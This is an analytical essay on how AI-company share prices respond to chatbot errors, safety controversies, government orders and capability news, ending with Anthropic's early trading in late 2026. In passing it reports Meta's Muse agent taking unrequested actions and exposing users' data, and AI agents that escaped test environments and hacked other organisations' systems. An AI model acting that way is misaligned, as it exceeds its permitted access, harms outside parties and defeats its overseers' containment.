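Chatbots have embarrassed Alphabet and Meta several times. No government took a product off the market in the cases below, so these cases can't show what a ban would cost or whether investors had foreseen one. They can show whether investors sell when a chatbot malfunctions, and stockbrokers' notes and rivals' share prices give some evidence of why. Investors might sell because they fear a ban, lost customers or legal costs, or because they doubt that the company can compete in AI.

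The abnormal returns in the table are calculated with an assumed beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. With an assumed residual volatility of 1.5% a day, the threshold for significance is again 2.9%.

| Date | News | Share | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard makes a factual error in an advertisement | Alphabet −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.4% | Weak Google event; Microsoft had shown its new search engine the day before |
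| 26 February 2024 | Fallout from false historical images by Google's Gemini | Alphabet −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0% | Two critical brokers' notes |
| Mid-August 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children | Meta +0.1% | About flat | About 0% | Strong results two weeks earlier |

### The Bard error of February 2023

Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, introduced Bard on 6 February 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. In a promotional video, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done that in 2004 (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed down 7.7% (The Star, 2023, *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*).

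The abnormal loss was about $85 billion, more than twice the threshold for significance. The true figure is probably a little higher, because Alphabet was the biggest drag on the S&P 500 that day and the model attributes part of its loss to the market. Comments by Federal Reserve officials about further interest rate rises also weighed on shares, according to Valetkevitch (2023), but the market return already accounts for most of that.

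Fear of a ban is a poor explanation for the fall in Alphabet's share price after Bard gave a wrong answer about a telescope. The error hurt nobody and created no legal costs. Google had not yet released Bard to the public, so Bard had no customers to lose and a ban would have stopped no sales. Google's search engine did have many customers to lose.

The evidence suggests that Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error because investors doubted Google's ability to compete. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, report that Google gave a presentation the same morning with no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT built in the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that Google had been scrambling to catch up and had rushed the announcement.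 A strategist at a fund that owned shares in both companies said that people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business.

Microsoft's shares rose around 3% during the day. If investors had been worried that governments would restrict chatbots, Microsoft should have fallen too, since it had just added one to its search engine. Some of its gain may have been a delayed response to its own launch.

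Daily prices can't show how much of Alphabet's loss in market value came from the error and how much from the disappointing presentation, because Reuters reported the error just before the presentation began. The figure in "A robot's $100 billion error" is therefore a doubtful measure of the error's effect. Alphabet might have lost nearly as much after the same presentation without the error.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

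On Thursday 22 February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after users found that it produced false historical pictures, most notoriously of racially diverse Nazis. Google's shares closed 4.44% lower the following Monday, according to TipRanks' *Google’s (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Issues with AI Tools Hurt Its Stock*. The S&P 500 fell 0.4% that day, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024).

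Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* puts Alphabet's loss since Google paused the Gemini feature on a Thursday at 5.4%, against 0.3% for the S&P 500. More than four-fifths of Alphabet's loss came the following Monday, two trading days after the pause. An event study with that Thursday as day 0 and a window of [-1,+1] would have missed Monday's fall.

Two brokers published notes between the pause and the fall. Greek Reporter (2024) quotes Rob Sanderson of Loop Capital, who on the Sunday called the affair "a meaningful blunder" and said that Google was "trailing and mis-executing". On the Monday, Melius Research warned that people might come to see Google as an unreliable source for AI, creating an opening for competitors. Barchart links that day's fall to the Melius note. Complaints had also spread to Gemini's written answers. The Irish Times' *Google investors worried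 by latest AI blunders* (2024) mentions an answer in which the chatbot found it "impossible to say" whether Elon Musk's memes were worse than Adolf Hitler.

The two notes support different explanations for Alphabet's drop. Sanderson doubted Google's competence, while Melius expected users to leave. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*, Melius thought AI was about to change how people search, which would give rivals more opportunities if many users worried about Google's errors and bias. Search was Alphabet's largest source of revenue, so losing a small share of search users would matter more than the failure of the image tool.

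Neither broker mentioned a ban in its published remarks, and the size of the fall also makes fear of a ban an unlikely explanation. If a ban on Google's AI products would have cost Alphabet 20% of its value, investors' estimate of the probability of a ban would have had to rise by 20 percentage points to explain a 4% fall. Google had itself already withdrawn the feature, and the head of its AI laboratory said on the Monday that the company hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks.

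Rivals' share prices are little help here. Even if Microsoft had gained half of the $70 billion that Alphabet lost, its value of roughly $3 trillion would have risen by only about 1.2%, well within an ordinary day's movement.

### Meta's chatbot rules and the European inquiry

Harm to users was much more prominent in Meta's case. In August 2025 Reuters published internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. On 15 August US Senator Josh Hawley sent the company a letter telling it to preserve its records for a congressional investigation (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). Senator Ron Wyden argued that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, should not cover AI-generated text.

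Meta's shares closed up 0.14% after the report, according to Webull. They had gained more than 11% over the month in which Hawley opened his inquiry, mainly because of strong quarterly results, according to TipRanks. Since the shares did not fall, there is no decline to attribute to any of the four possible causes.

For Meta, which was worth about $2 trillion, the threshold is a loss of almost $60 billion, so fines, lawsuits and new rules costing $20 billion would have gone undetected. But investors probably expected much lower costs, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and a complete ban on children using its chatbots would have barely affected that business.

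On 3 December 2026, the European Union stepped up an investigation of Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated likenesses of public figures. This coincided with a fall of more than 2% in Meta's shares before the New York market opened, according to 观点新媒体's *欧盟就AI诈骗升级对Meta调查 美股盘前跌超2%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Few people trade before the opening, and a price from that period is not comparable with a closing return.

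Legal cost is the most natural explanation for the fall in Meta's shares, but it may not explain all of it. The EU's Digital Services Act, the law behind the inquiry, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. If Meta was worth $1.5 trillion, a 2% fall reduced its value by $30 billion. Investors may have expected Meta to lose paying advertisers as it removed scams, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the inquiry. A ban on Facebook was a remote possibility, and the inquiry was about advertisements, not an AI model.

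### How prices respond to news about capability

The largest falls in AI-related shares have followed news about what models can do or what they cost to build. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download and that appeared cheap to train. Investors questioned whether AI developers still needed to buy so many expensive chips. On 27 January Nvidia, the main seller of those chips, fell 17% and lost $589 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

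Nvidia's loss alone accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's fall. With a beta of 1.5, its abnormal return is about −15% measured against the full index and about −16% if Nvidia is excluded from the index. The timing is harder to deal with. DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, a week before the crash, so investors were reacting to a new understanding of information that was already public. A researcher using a three-day window around the release would have found no effect.

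Other capability news has moved large companies by similar or smaller amounts:

- On 25 November 2025, Nvidia lost as much as $250 billion in a morning after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge*, describes this as a response to Google's new lead.
- On 23 February 2026, IBM fell 13% on what Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* calls vague worries about AI. The S&P 500 lost 1% that day, partly because of new US tariffs, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).
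- On 22 June 2026, Alphabet fell 5% after two leading researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic. The loss of $225 billion was the company's largest in one day up to then, according to Parameter.
- A month later Alphabet fell more than 7% when it raised its spending plans to as much as $205 billion for the year, according to Fortune (2026). This was news about the cost of AI, and it came with a large increase in cloud revenue that investors ignored.

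News of a court ruling about harm to users came out on the day of Alphabet's June fall. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) reports that a California court had refused Google and YouTube a new trial after a jury found that they had designed their platforms to be addictive for young people. The refusal opened the way to damages and more lawsuits. The article describes the researchers' departure as the trigger for the fall and the ruling as an additional pressure, but how much each contributed can't be determined from daily prices.

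### Studies of many model releases

Famous cases show how large a market reaction can be, but not how large it usually is. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 65 model releases between 2024 and 2026, 29 of them by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI). They measured AI use from records of 380 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models. They calculated each listed company's "AI beta", a measure of how closely its shares follow the growth in AI use, and compared the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas with the fifth with the lowest.

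The high-beta group outperformed the low-beta group by 1.7% between the day of a release by one of the five leading developers and the fifth trading day after it. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Measured from five days before a release, the unadjusted gap was about 3.5%, so much of the gain came before the official announcement, evidently because investors had anticipated some releases or heard about them early. The gap was smaller for releases by smaller developers, at about 2%.

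The study measures how investors shift their bets on which companies will gain from AI, not how the developers' own shares move. The average AI beta in the technology industry is close to zero, and the highest in the S&P 500 belongs to AppLovin, which makes software for advertising mobile apps. Even so, the study suggests that a typical major release moves the most sensitive shares by one or two percentage points relative to the least sensitive, far less than DeepSeek moved Nvidia.

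Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tracked prices around 23 releases of open models, which anyone can download, and 24 releases of closed ones, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones.

The results for shares are much less certain. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When the 2025 releases are included, the difference for Google and Amazon becomes slightly positive, and many of the estimates are not statistically significant. Such long windows make insignificant estimates almost inevitable, because for a share with a volatility of 1.5% a day, the 31-day return, averaged over 23 events, has to exceed about 3.4%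 to be statistically significant. One event can also dominate the average. The DeepSeek crash alone lowers Nvidia's average over the 23 open releases by about 0.7 percentage points.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, examined stock returns around Anthropic's publicity about using its models to update old code. Gong compared eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture, with sixteen financial companies that use such systems and seven large software companies. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might replace the eight service companies. Around 24 February 2026, those eight had an average abnormal return of −6.39% over the window [-1,+1], and the financial companies had −2.61%.

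Most of this reaction came on 23 February, the day before the event, when IBM fell 13%. About 5.5 points of the service companies' loss came that day, and their average over [0,+1] was only −0.92%. Gong uses the seven software companies' return as the normal return, but software shares were also among the biggest losers on 23 February because of fears of AI competition, so the estimate probably understates the service companies' loss.

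Gong chose 24 February as the main event partly because it "generates the strongest cross-sectional separation in the data". Choosing the date with the clearest price reaction makes a large reaction almost certain. At one of the other two dates, in early March, the service companies' average was −0.04%. Gong rightly presents the exercise as an illustration.

### Does safety news move prices less?

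In the cases above, news about capability and cost produced falls of 5% to 17%, while news that a product might be harming children produced no measurable fall. A comparison within one company is possible for Meta, but only using premarket prices. Its shares were down more than 2% on the European inquiry in December 2026 and about 3% on 22 October, when investors were weighing the growth of its AI agent business against rising costs, according to Reuters' *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs* (2026).

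Bard and Gemini are hard to place on either side because both were failures of a model's output, but the brokers discussed them as evidence about Google's competence. Investors may well react to what an incident reveals about product quality. If so, a mistake that harms no one can lower a company's share price more than a policy that endangers children.

The comparison is still weak. Nvidia gets most of its revenue from AI spending, while chatbots are a minor part of Meta's business, so the same amount of worry would move Nvidia's shares further. The safety news also didn't make a ban on any major product likely. If a government had ordered Google to shut down its search engine, Google's shares would surely have fallen by more than 17%.

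### Why the remembered cases mislead

Reporters and researchers tend to remember a controversy partly because the share price fell. Bove's article and Fox Business' both give the size of Alphabet's loss in their headlines, but headlines about some other incidents don't mention a share price. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described Meta's personal agent, Muse, taking actions nobody had asked for, and employees' fears that it was exposing private data. Six days later, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that several US states were investigating claims that Muse had shown users other people's bank balances. These incidents are arguably more serious than a mistake about a telescope, but a list built from memory or from stories about share prices would probably omit them.

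If 200 AI controversies in a year had no effect on share prices, about five would still coincide with statistically significant falls, averaging about −3.5%. Gemini's −4.0% would not be unusual among them. The brokers' notes are the main reason to believe that the Gemini controversy caused the fall, but brokers also write notes to explain falls that have already begun. Bard's −6.4% is more than four times the assumed daily volatility, so chance is a much less likely explanation, but the Google presentation could also explain the fall.

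Selection also affects capability news. People remember DeepSeek's R1 because Nvidia crashed, while the 22 other open releases in Björkegren's sample are little known. Nvidia's 17% fall and Alphabet's 7.7% fall over Bard are the most extreme cases of each type of news. The more frequent type will tend to have the larger extreme, even if the typical reaction is the same.

### A sample drawn before looking at prices

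A researcher can avoid this problem by starting from a catalogue of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The researcher would include every entry between two dates in which a listed company developed or operated the system. This would exclude all entries about OpenAI and most of those about Anthropic.

The researcher would then write down the remaining rules before downloading any share prices. Day 0 would be the first trading day after the first press report, since the harm may have occurred months earlier. The window might be [0,+1] for every incident. The rules would define serious incidents by what happened, such as a death or the opening of an official investigation, and never by how much attention they received. The results would include every incident, whether the share price fell, rose or did not move.

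For a fair comparison, the capability news should come from a list made in the same way. The release calendars of Borri and colleagues and of Björkegren are a good start because they record when developers released models, regardless of how prices then moved. Strict dating rules can miss slow reactions, and a two-day window would exclude those in both the DeepSeek and Gemini cases. Repeating the analysis with a ten-day window would catch slower reactions but add much more noise.

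With a two-day window and a volatility of 1.5% a day, a study needs about 35 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting an average share price fall of 1%, and about 140 for a fall of 0.5%, which is still $10 billion at a company worth $2 trillion. The incidents would also have to be reasonably independent, since ten complaints about one chatbot in a single week count as little more than one incident.

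A catalogue doesn't remove the bias completely, because it relies on press reports. The press covers an incident more after the company's shares fall, so that incident is more likely to be included. One remedy is to keep only incidents first reported while the market was closed, when the reporter could not have known how the price would react. Another is to use official filings, such as the crash reports that companies testing automated cars must file with US regulators however their shares move.

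## Single-case evidence: government orders, safety pauses and Anthropic's shares

No government took a chatbot off the market over the Bard, Gemini or Meta controversies. In June 2026 the United States took two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market, but their developer, Anthropic, did not go public until five months later. Its short share price history covers a voluntary delay to training, a run of news about encryption and a report that European regulators plan to investigate the company.

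### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Commerce's order was hard to foresee. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

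Amazon and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic were too small for their share prices to reveal how investors reacted to news about Anthropic. A 5% fall on 22 June erased $225 billion of Alphabet's value, which implies that the company was worth about $4.5 trillion. If Alphabet owned 15% of Anthropic, and Anthropic was already worth $1.1 trillion, its approximate value at the November offer price, the stake would have been worth $165 billion, or 3.7% of Alphabet.

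A one-day fall in Alphabet's shares has to exceed about 2.9%, or $130 billion, to stand out from ordinary movement. The order would have had to cut Anthropic's value by almost four-fifths for the loss on Alphabet's 15% stake to be that large. If Amazon was worth $2.5 trillion and also owned 15%, the required cut would be 44%.

A 19-day withdrawal is very unlikely to have done that much damage. Anthropic's sales in the year before its listing were roughly $30 billion to $40 billion, judging by its price of about 40 times sales. Losing every sale for 19 days would have cost it about $2 billion, and Alphabet's share of that would have been about $300 million. The real loss was smaller because Anthropic could still sell its other models. Investors could have lost much more only if they believed that more such orders would follow.

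Alphabet is also a poor proxy because a ban on Anthropic would reduce the value of its stake and its cloud sales of Anthropic's models, but may bring customers to its own Gemini models. Amazon's models compete less directly with Anthropic's, so Amazon's shares would give a clearer signal, though still a weak one.

The timing also makes the order's effect on share prices hard to isolate. The order came on a Friday, the same day SpaceX began trading after what was then the largest share offering ever. Ten days later, Alphabet's shares fell on the departure of two leading researchers, so a window long enough to include the restoration on 1 July would also include that fall.

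Private deals are too infrequent to show the effect of a 19-day order. Investors who paid $83 a share in November knew about the withdrawal and still valued the company at more than $1 trillion. They might have paid more without the withdrawal.

The order may also have changed the outlook for Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Any contagion would therefore have shown up first in OpenAI's shares, but OpenAI was also private.

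### The Pentagon's designation

The other government action against Anthropic followed a dispute over military use of its Claude models, not an accident. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of defence work.

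In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

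Anthropic was private when both rulings were issued. Had it been listed, they would have made a good pair of events to study, because one was good news, the other was bad, and both had exact dates. The effect on Amazon's and Alphabet's shares would have been even harder to detect than that of the June order, because the designation covered one kind of customer and the June order covered everyone. Any ruling on the rehearing that comes after the listing would be the first in the case issued while Anthropic had a public share price.

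A share-price discount for ban risk would also not measure how dangerous a company's products are, because it could reflect fear of either of two government actions. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic because the company wanted limits on how the military used its models, so an investor who allowed for that risk would mark down a developer for being cautious. An investor who feared a repeat of the June order might instead mark down the developer with the most powerful models.

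### What the prospectus said and what investors paid

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic's included harms that few companies would mention. The company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). It also presented the offering as a step towards reducing the risks it believes AI poses. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

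Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which the company sold at $83 each. The offering, a private placement and extra shares for the underwriters (the banks that managed the sale) together raised $119.5 billion for the company and its co-founders (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The shares rose as much as 39% on the first day and closed up 17% at $97.17 (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut*).

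That 17% gain was measured from the $83 offer price chosen by Anthropic and its banks, and banks commonly set offer prices below what investors turn out to be willing to pay. The gain was not a reaction to news about safety, since the warnings had been public for more than three weeks and buyers could already take them into account.

Investors who could read such warnings still valued the company at more than $1 trillion on average across the outcomes they imagined, so they cannot have thought a ruinous ban was nearly certain. That valuation is much weaker evidence that they thought a ban was unlikely, because nobody can observe what the shares would be worth without the risk.

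For Boeing in early 2019, brokers' forecasts gave a rough check on that missing value, and they made a 50% chance of a ban hard to believe. The same check doesn't work for Anthropic. Suppose investors saw a 50% chance of a ban that would reduce the company's value by 80%. At a price of $83, the shares would be worth 83 / 0.6, or about $138, without the risk. The broker Canaccord had a target of $135 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Its analysts were almost certainly more optimistic about growth than the market, rather than ignoring a large risk that everyone else saw, but the prices are consistent with either explanation.

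The warnings reveal little about how likely the risks are. A company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus may face shareholder lawsuits if the risk comes true, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything, including runaway AI, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

Extreme harm would mostly fall on people other than shareholders. Because of limited liability, a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would lower the value of a company worth $1.1 trillion by only about $11 billion. The risk of a catastrophe that also ruined investors would probably lower it even less, since those who sold in time would have nothing to spend the money on.

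Funds that track an index must hold its shares at whatever price the market sets, so their purchases don't reflect a view on the risk. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Intropic that such funds might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

### The first six days of trading

Anthropic's shares lost much of their first-day gain on Friday 20 November. Around midday they traded at $87.28, about 10% below the previous close. Reuters reports that investors questioned whether AI spending would pay off soon enough and whether the company's valuation could last.

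Plenty of other news could explain the fall. Bloomberg linked an earlier drop, after Thursday's close, to Apple's plans for its own AI agent. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 14.5% in Tokyo, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost about 6%, according to Dina. Nvidia fell 14% in New York (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares were new and expensive, and it was one of the worst days of the year for AI shares. By midday they had lost less than Nvidia's did by the close.

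By the day of Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day, and the shares rose 17%. We can infer little about the protest's effect from this rise, because the offer price was not a market price and the critics' arguments were already well known.

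The shares then moved out of step with the rest of the market:

- On Monday 23 November they slid while AI infrastructure shares surged on the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*.
- On 24 November they fell 9% in the morning, to below the offer price, and finished the day sharply lower, as CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reports.
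- On 25 November they rose while AI infrastructure shares fell, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*.
- On 27 November, after the Thanksgiving holiday, they gained 10.98%, and the Nasdaq Composite rose about 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

Six days of trading give only five close-to-close returns, far too few to estimate a beta, especially since the shares moved in the opposite direction from other AI shares on two of those days.

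The share moved by about 10% on several of the same days, so a daily volatility of 8% is a reasonable guess. At that volatility, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed about 16% to be statistically significant. Boeing's largest one-day fall after the second MAX crash was less than half that.

### The training delay of 30 November

Before the market opened on Monday 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would spend the time on security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). No specific incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45.

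After a company slowed down its main product for safety reasons, its market value rose by $190 billion. This does not show that markets reward caution, or that investors had feared a ban and now feared it less, because the gain was no larger than the share price's normal fluctuations and several other things happened on the same day.

The comparison with similar companies helps a little. According to the Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, Nvidia 1.4%, the chipmaker Broadcom 3.8% and Alphabet 7.4%. Alphabet is the closest match because it develops competing models. Anthropic's gain beyond these moves was between 8.5 points (measured against Alphabet) and 14.4 points (measured against the Nasdaq), which is below the threshold of 16.

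Alphabet's stake in Anthropic can't explain Alphabet's rise, because 15% of $190 billion is about $29 billion, less than 1% of Alphabet's value. Investors might have thought that a delay at Anthropic would let Google catch up, but then Anthropic's value should have fallen. News that was good for both companies, or separate good news about Alphabet, would explain the rise better.

A lower risk of a ban is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gain. If a ban would cost Anthropic 40% of its value, a 14% rise requires the probability of a ban to fall by about 35 percentage points, so investors would have had to think a ban at least 35% likely on the Friday before. Even if a ban would cost 80% and the gain were only 8.5 points, the probability would have to fall by about 11 points, which is a lot to expect from a voluntary six-week delay.

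The essay may even have made a ban more likely. Amodei called for mandatory testing and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. Investors who thought Congress might act on his proposals should have raised their estimate of the chance that a government would one day stop an Anthropic model. They might still have welcomed the proposals, since strict testing rules can protect a large developer from smaller rivals, as the old trucking rules protected established carriers.

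정 reports that some in the market thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. Businesses that depend on Claude may prefer a supplier that takes security seriously, and investors may have read the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt far enough ahead to wait. The announcement also came with a denial that anything had gone wrong, whereas an unexplained delay would probably have frightened people.

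The timing supports the view that reassurance drove part of the gain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the shares were up roughly 7% at the market open, after the essay came out. They gained about another 8% between the open and the close. Investors may have needed the day to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but the later gain could just as easily have come from other news.

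The delay also put little revenue at risk. Even if Anthropic eventually lost six weeks of all its sales at the past year's rate, the loss would be $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion, or less than 0.4% of its market value. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the greater danger was losing a lead. Investors who thought that unlikely had almost no reason to value the company less after the announcement.

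The shares had already begun to rebound on the Friday, rising 11% before anyone outside the company could have traded on the essay, unless it had leaked. Monday's close implies a price of about $82.80 on 25 November, just under the offer price, and a gain of nearly 29% over the next two sessions. 정 attributes part of Monday's rise to bargain hunters. More than twice as many shares traded on Monday as on Friday, but Friday's session was shorter because American exchanges close early on the day after Thanksgiving.

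Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Nolan notes that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown. On Monday, according to 정, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, with Cloudflare gaining 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%.

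These gains are the best evidence that something other than the delay was moving prices. The fear that old encryption will fail gives companies a reason to spend more on security, which would help Cloudflare, while a pause in training gives investors no reason to buy its shares. The same report may well have lifted Anthropic's shares, because it was evidence of how capable its models are.

A rebound and excitement about the company's abilities explain the size of the gain better than a change in the risk of a ban does, though reassurance may account for some of the opening jump. The gain also doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because the other news could easily have hidden a fall of, say, 3% caused by it.

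A cleaner test may come in January, when Anthropic is due to decide whether it is satisfied with its progress on safety or will extend the delay. If an extension surprised investors on a day with little other news, the change in Anthropic's share price would isolate their view of the pause.

### Encryption and Europe in early December

The next four trading days brought more news of both kinds. The table compares Anthropic with Alphabet and Nvidia on the days when all three had closing prices.

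| Date | Anthropic | Alphabet | Nvidia | Main safety or regulatory news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | +15.9% | +7.4% | +1.4% | Training delay; reports of encryption weaknesses |
| 1 December | +4.1% | +1.6% | +2.7% | Anthropic plays down the danger to encryption |
| 2 December | About +1% | Down more than 2% | −3% | None about Anthropic in particular |
| 4 December | Probably about +4% | −2.1% | −7.8% | Report that the European Union plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI |

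The figures for 1 December come from 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026) and those for 2 December from 钛媒体's *美股收评：道指日线七连涨，Anthropic再创收盘新高，英伟达跌3%*, both Chinese business news reports. Anthropic outperformed Alphabet on all four days, by 2 to 9 points. No single gap is large enough to be significant for a share this volatile.

By 1 December, Anthropic had acknowledged that its AI had found weaknesses in some advanced encryption standards but insisted there was no danger, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic: Keine Gefahr durch Schwächen in Verschlüsselung* (2026). On 3 December, US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 that day and were trading at $119.68 around 1 p.m.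 Some cybersecurity shares also rose again.

In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they were withholding the methods. Markets were closed, so investors can first respond to the statement on Monday 7 December. A study that took that Monday as day 0 would miss the gain of about 30% in Anthropic's shares between the rumours and the afternoon of 3 December.

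Investors may have seen some chance of a government response despite the rise. The same discovery makes a model more valuable and gives officials a reason to control it, so a large gain from the added value could hide a smaller loss from fear of another order like June's.

Broken encryption would mainly harm the people who rely on it. Bitcoin's security depends on cryptography, and on 4 December its price fell below $50,000 for the first time since 2024. 东方财富网's *全球市场：纳指跌超2% 费城半导体指数跌逾6% 英伟达跌近8%* (2026) reports that shares in Strategy, which holds large amounts of bitcoin, fell 9.2% and shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell 6.2%. Technology shares also fell sharply that day, so encryption fears may explain only part of these falls. If they explain any, Anthropic's discovery lowered other companies' share prices while its own rose.

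On the same day, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of December. Both companies had disclosed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. EU law lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the European market, which would be a ban in the full sense.

Anthropic's shares were down 7% at 10.07 a.m. in New York, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026). The evidence for the close is weaker. 东方财富网's evening summary has the shares rising for a seventh straight day to a record, which fits the count of five straight gains up to 2 December. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), an AI-generated article, puts the gain at 4.1%. If that figure is right, the shares swung by about 11 percentage points within the day.

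Other news better explains the morning fall. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter, and SoftBank's shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo before New York opened, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors also learned that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the sell-off to these two stories and does not mention the European plans. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) does not mention the plans either.

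The comparison with other companies also suggests that the threat of a European ban did not worry investors. If it had, Anthropic should have done worse than AI companies that were not under investigation. Alphabet fell 2.1%, Amazon 1.7% and Microsoft 3.6%, according to 第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026), while Anthropic appears to have risen.

Two other pieces of news may have hidden a reaction. OpenAI's latest model had met a muted response, and some of its customers may have been moving to Claude, which could have helped Anthropic. Nasdaq had also announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Index funds were expected to buy roughly $6 billion of the shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). That is small compared with the $30 billion or more of Anthropic shares traded on 30 November, but traders often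 buy ahead of the funds.

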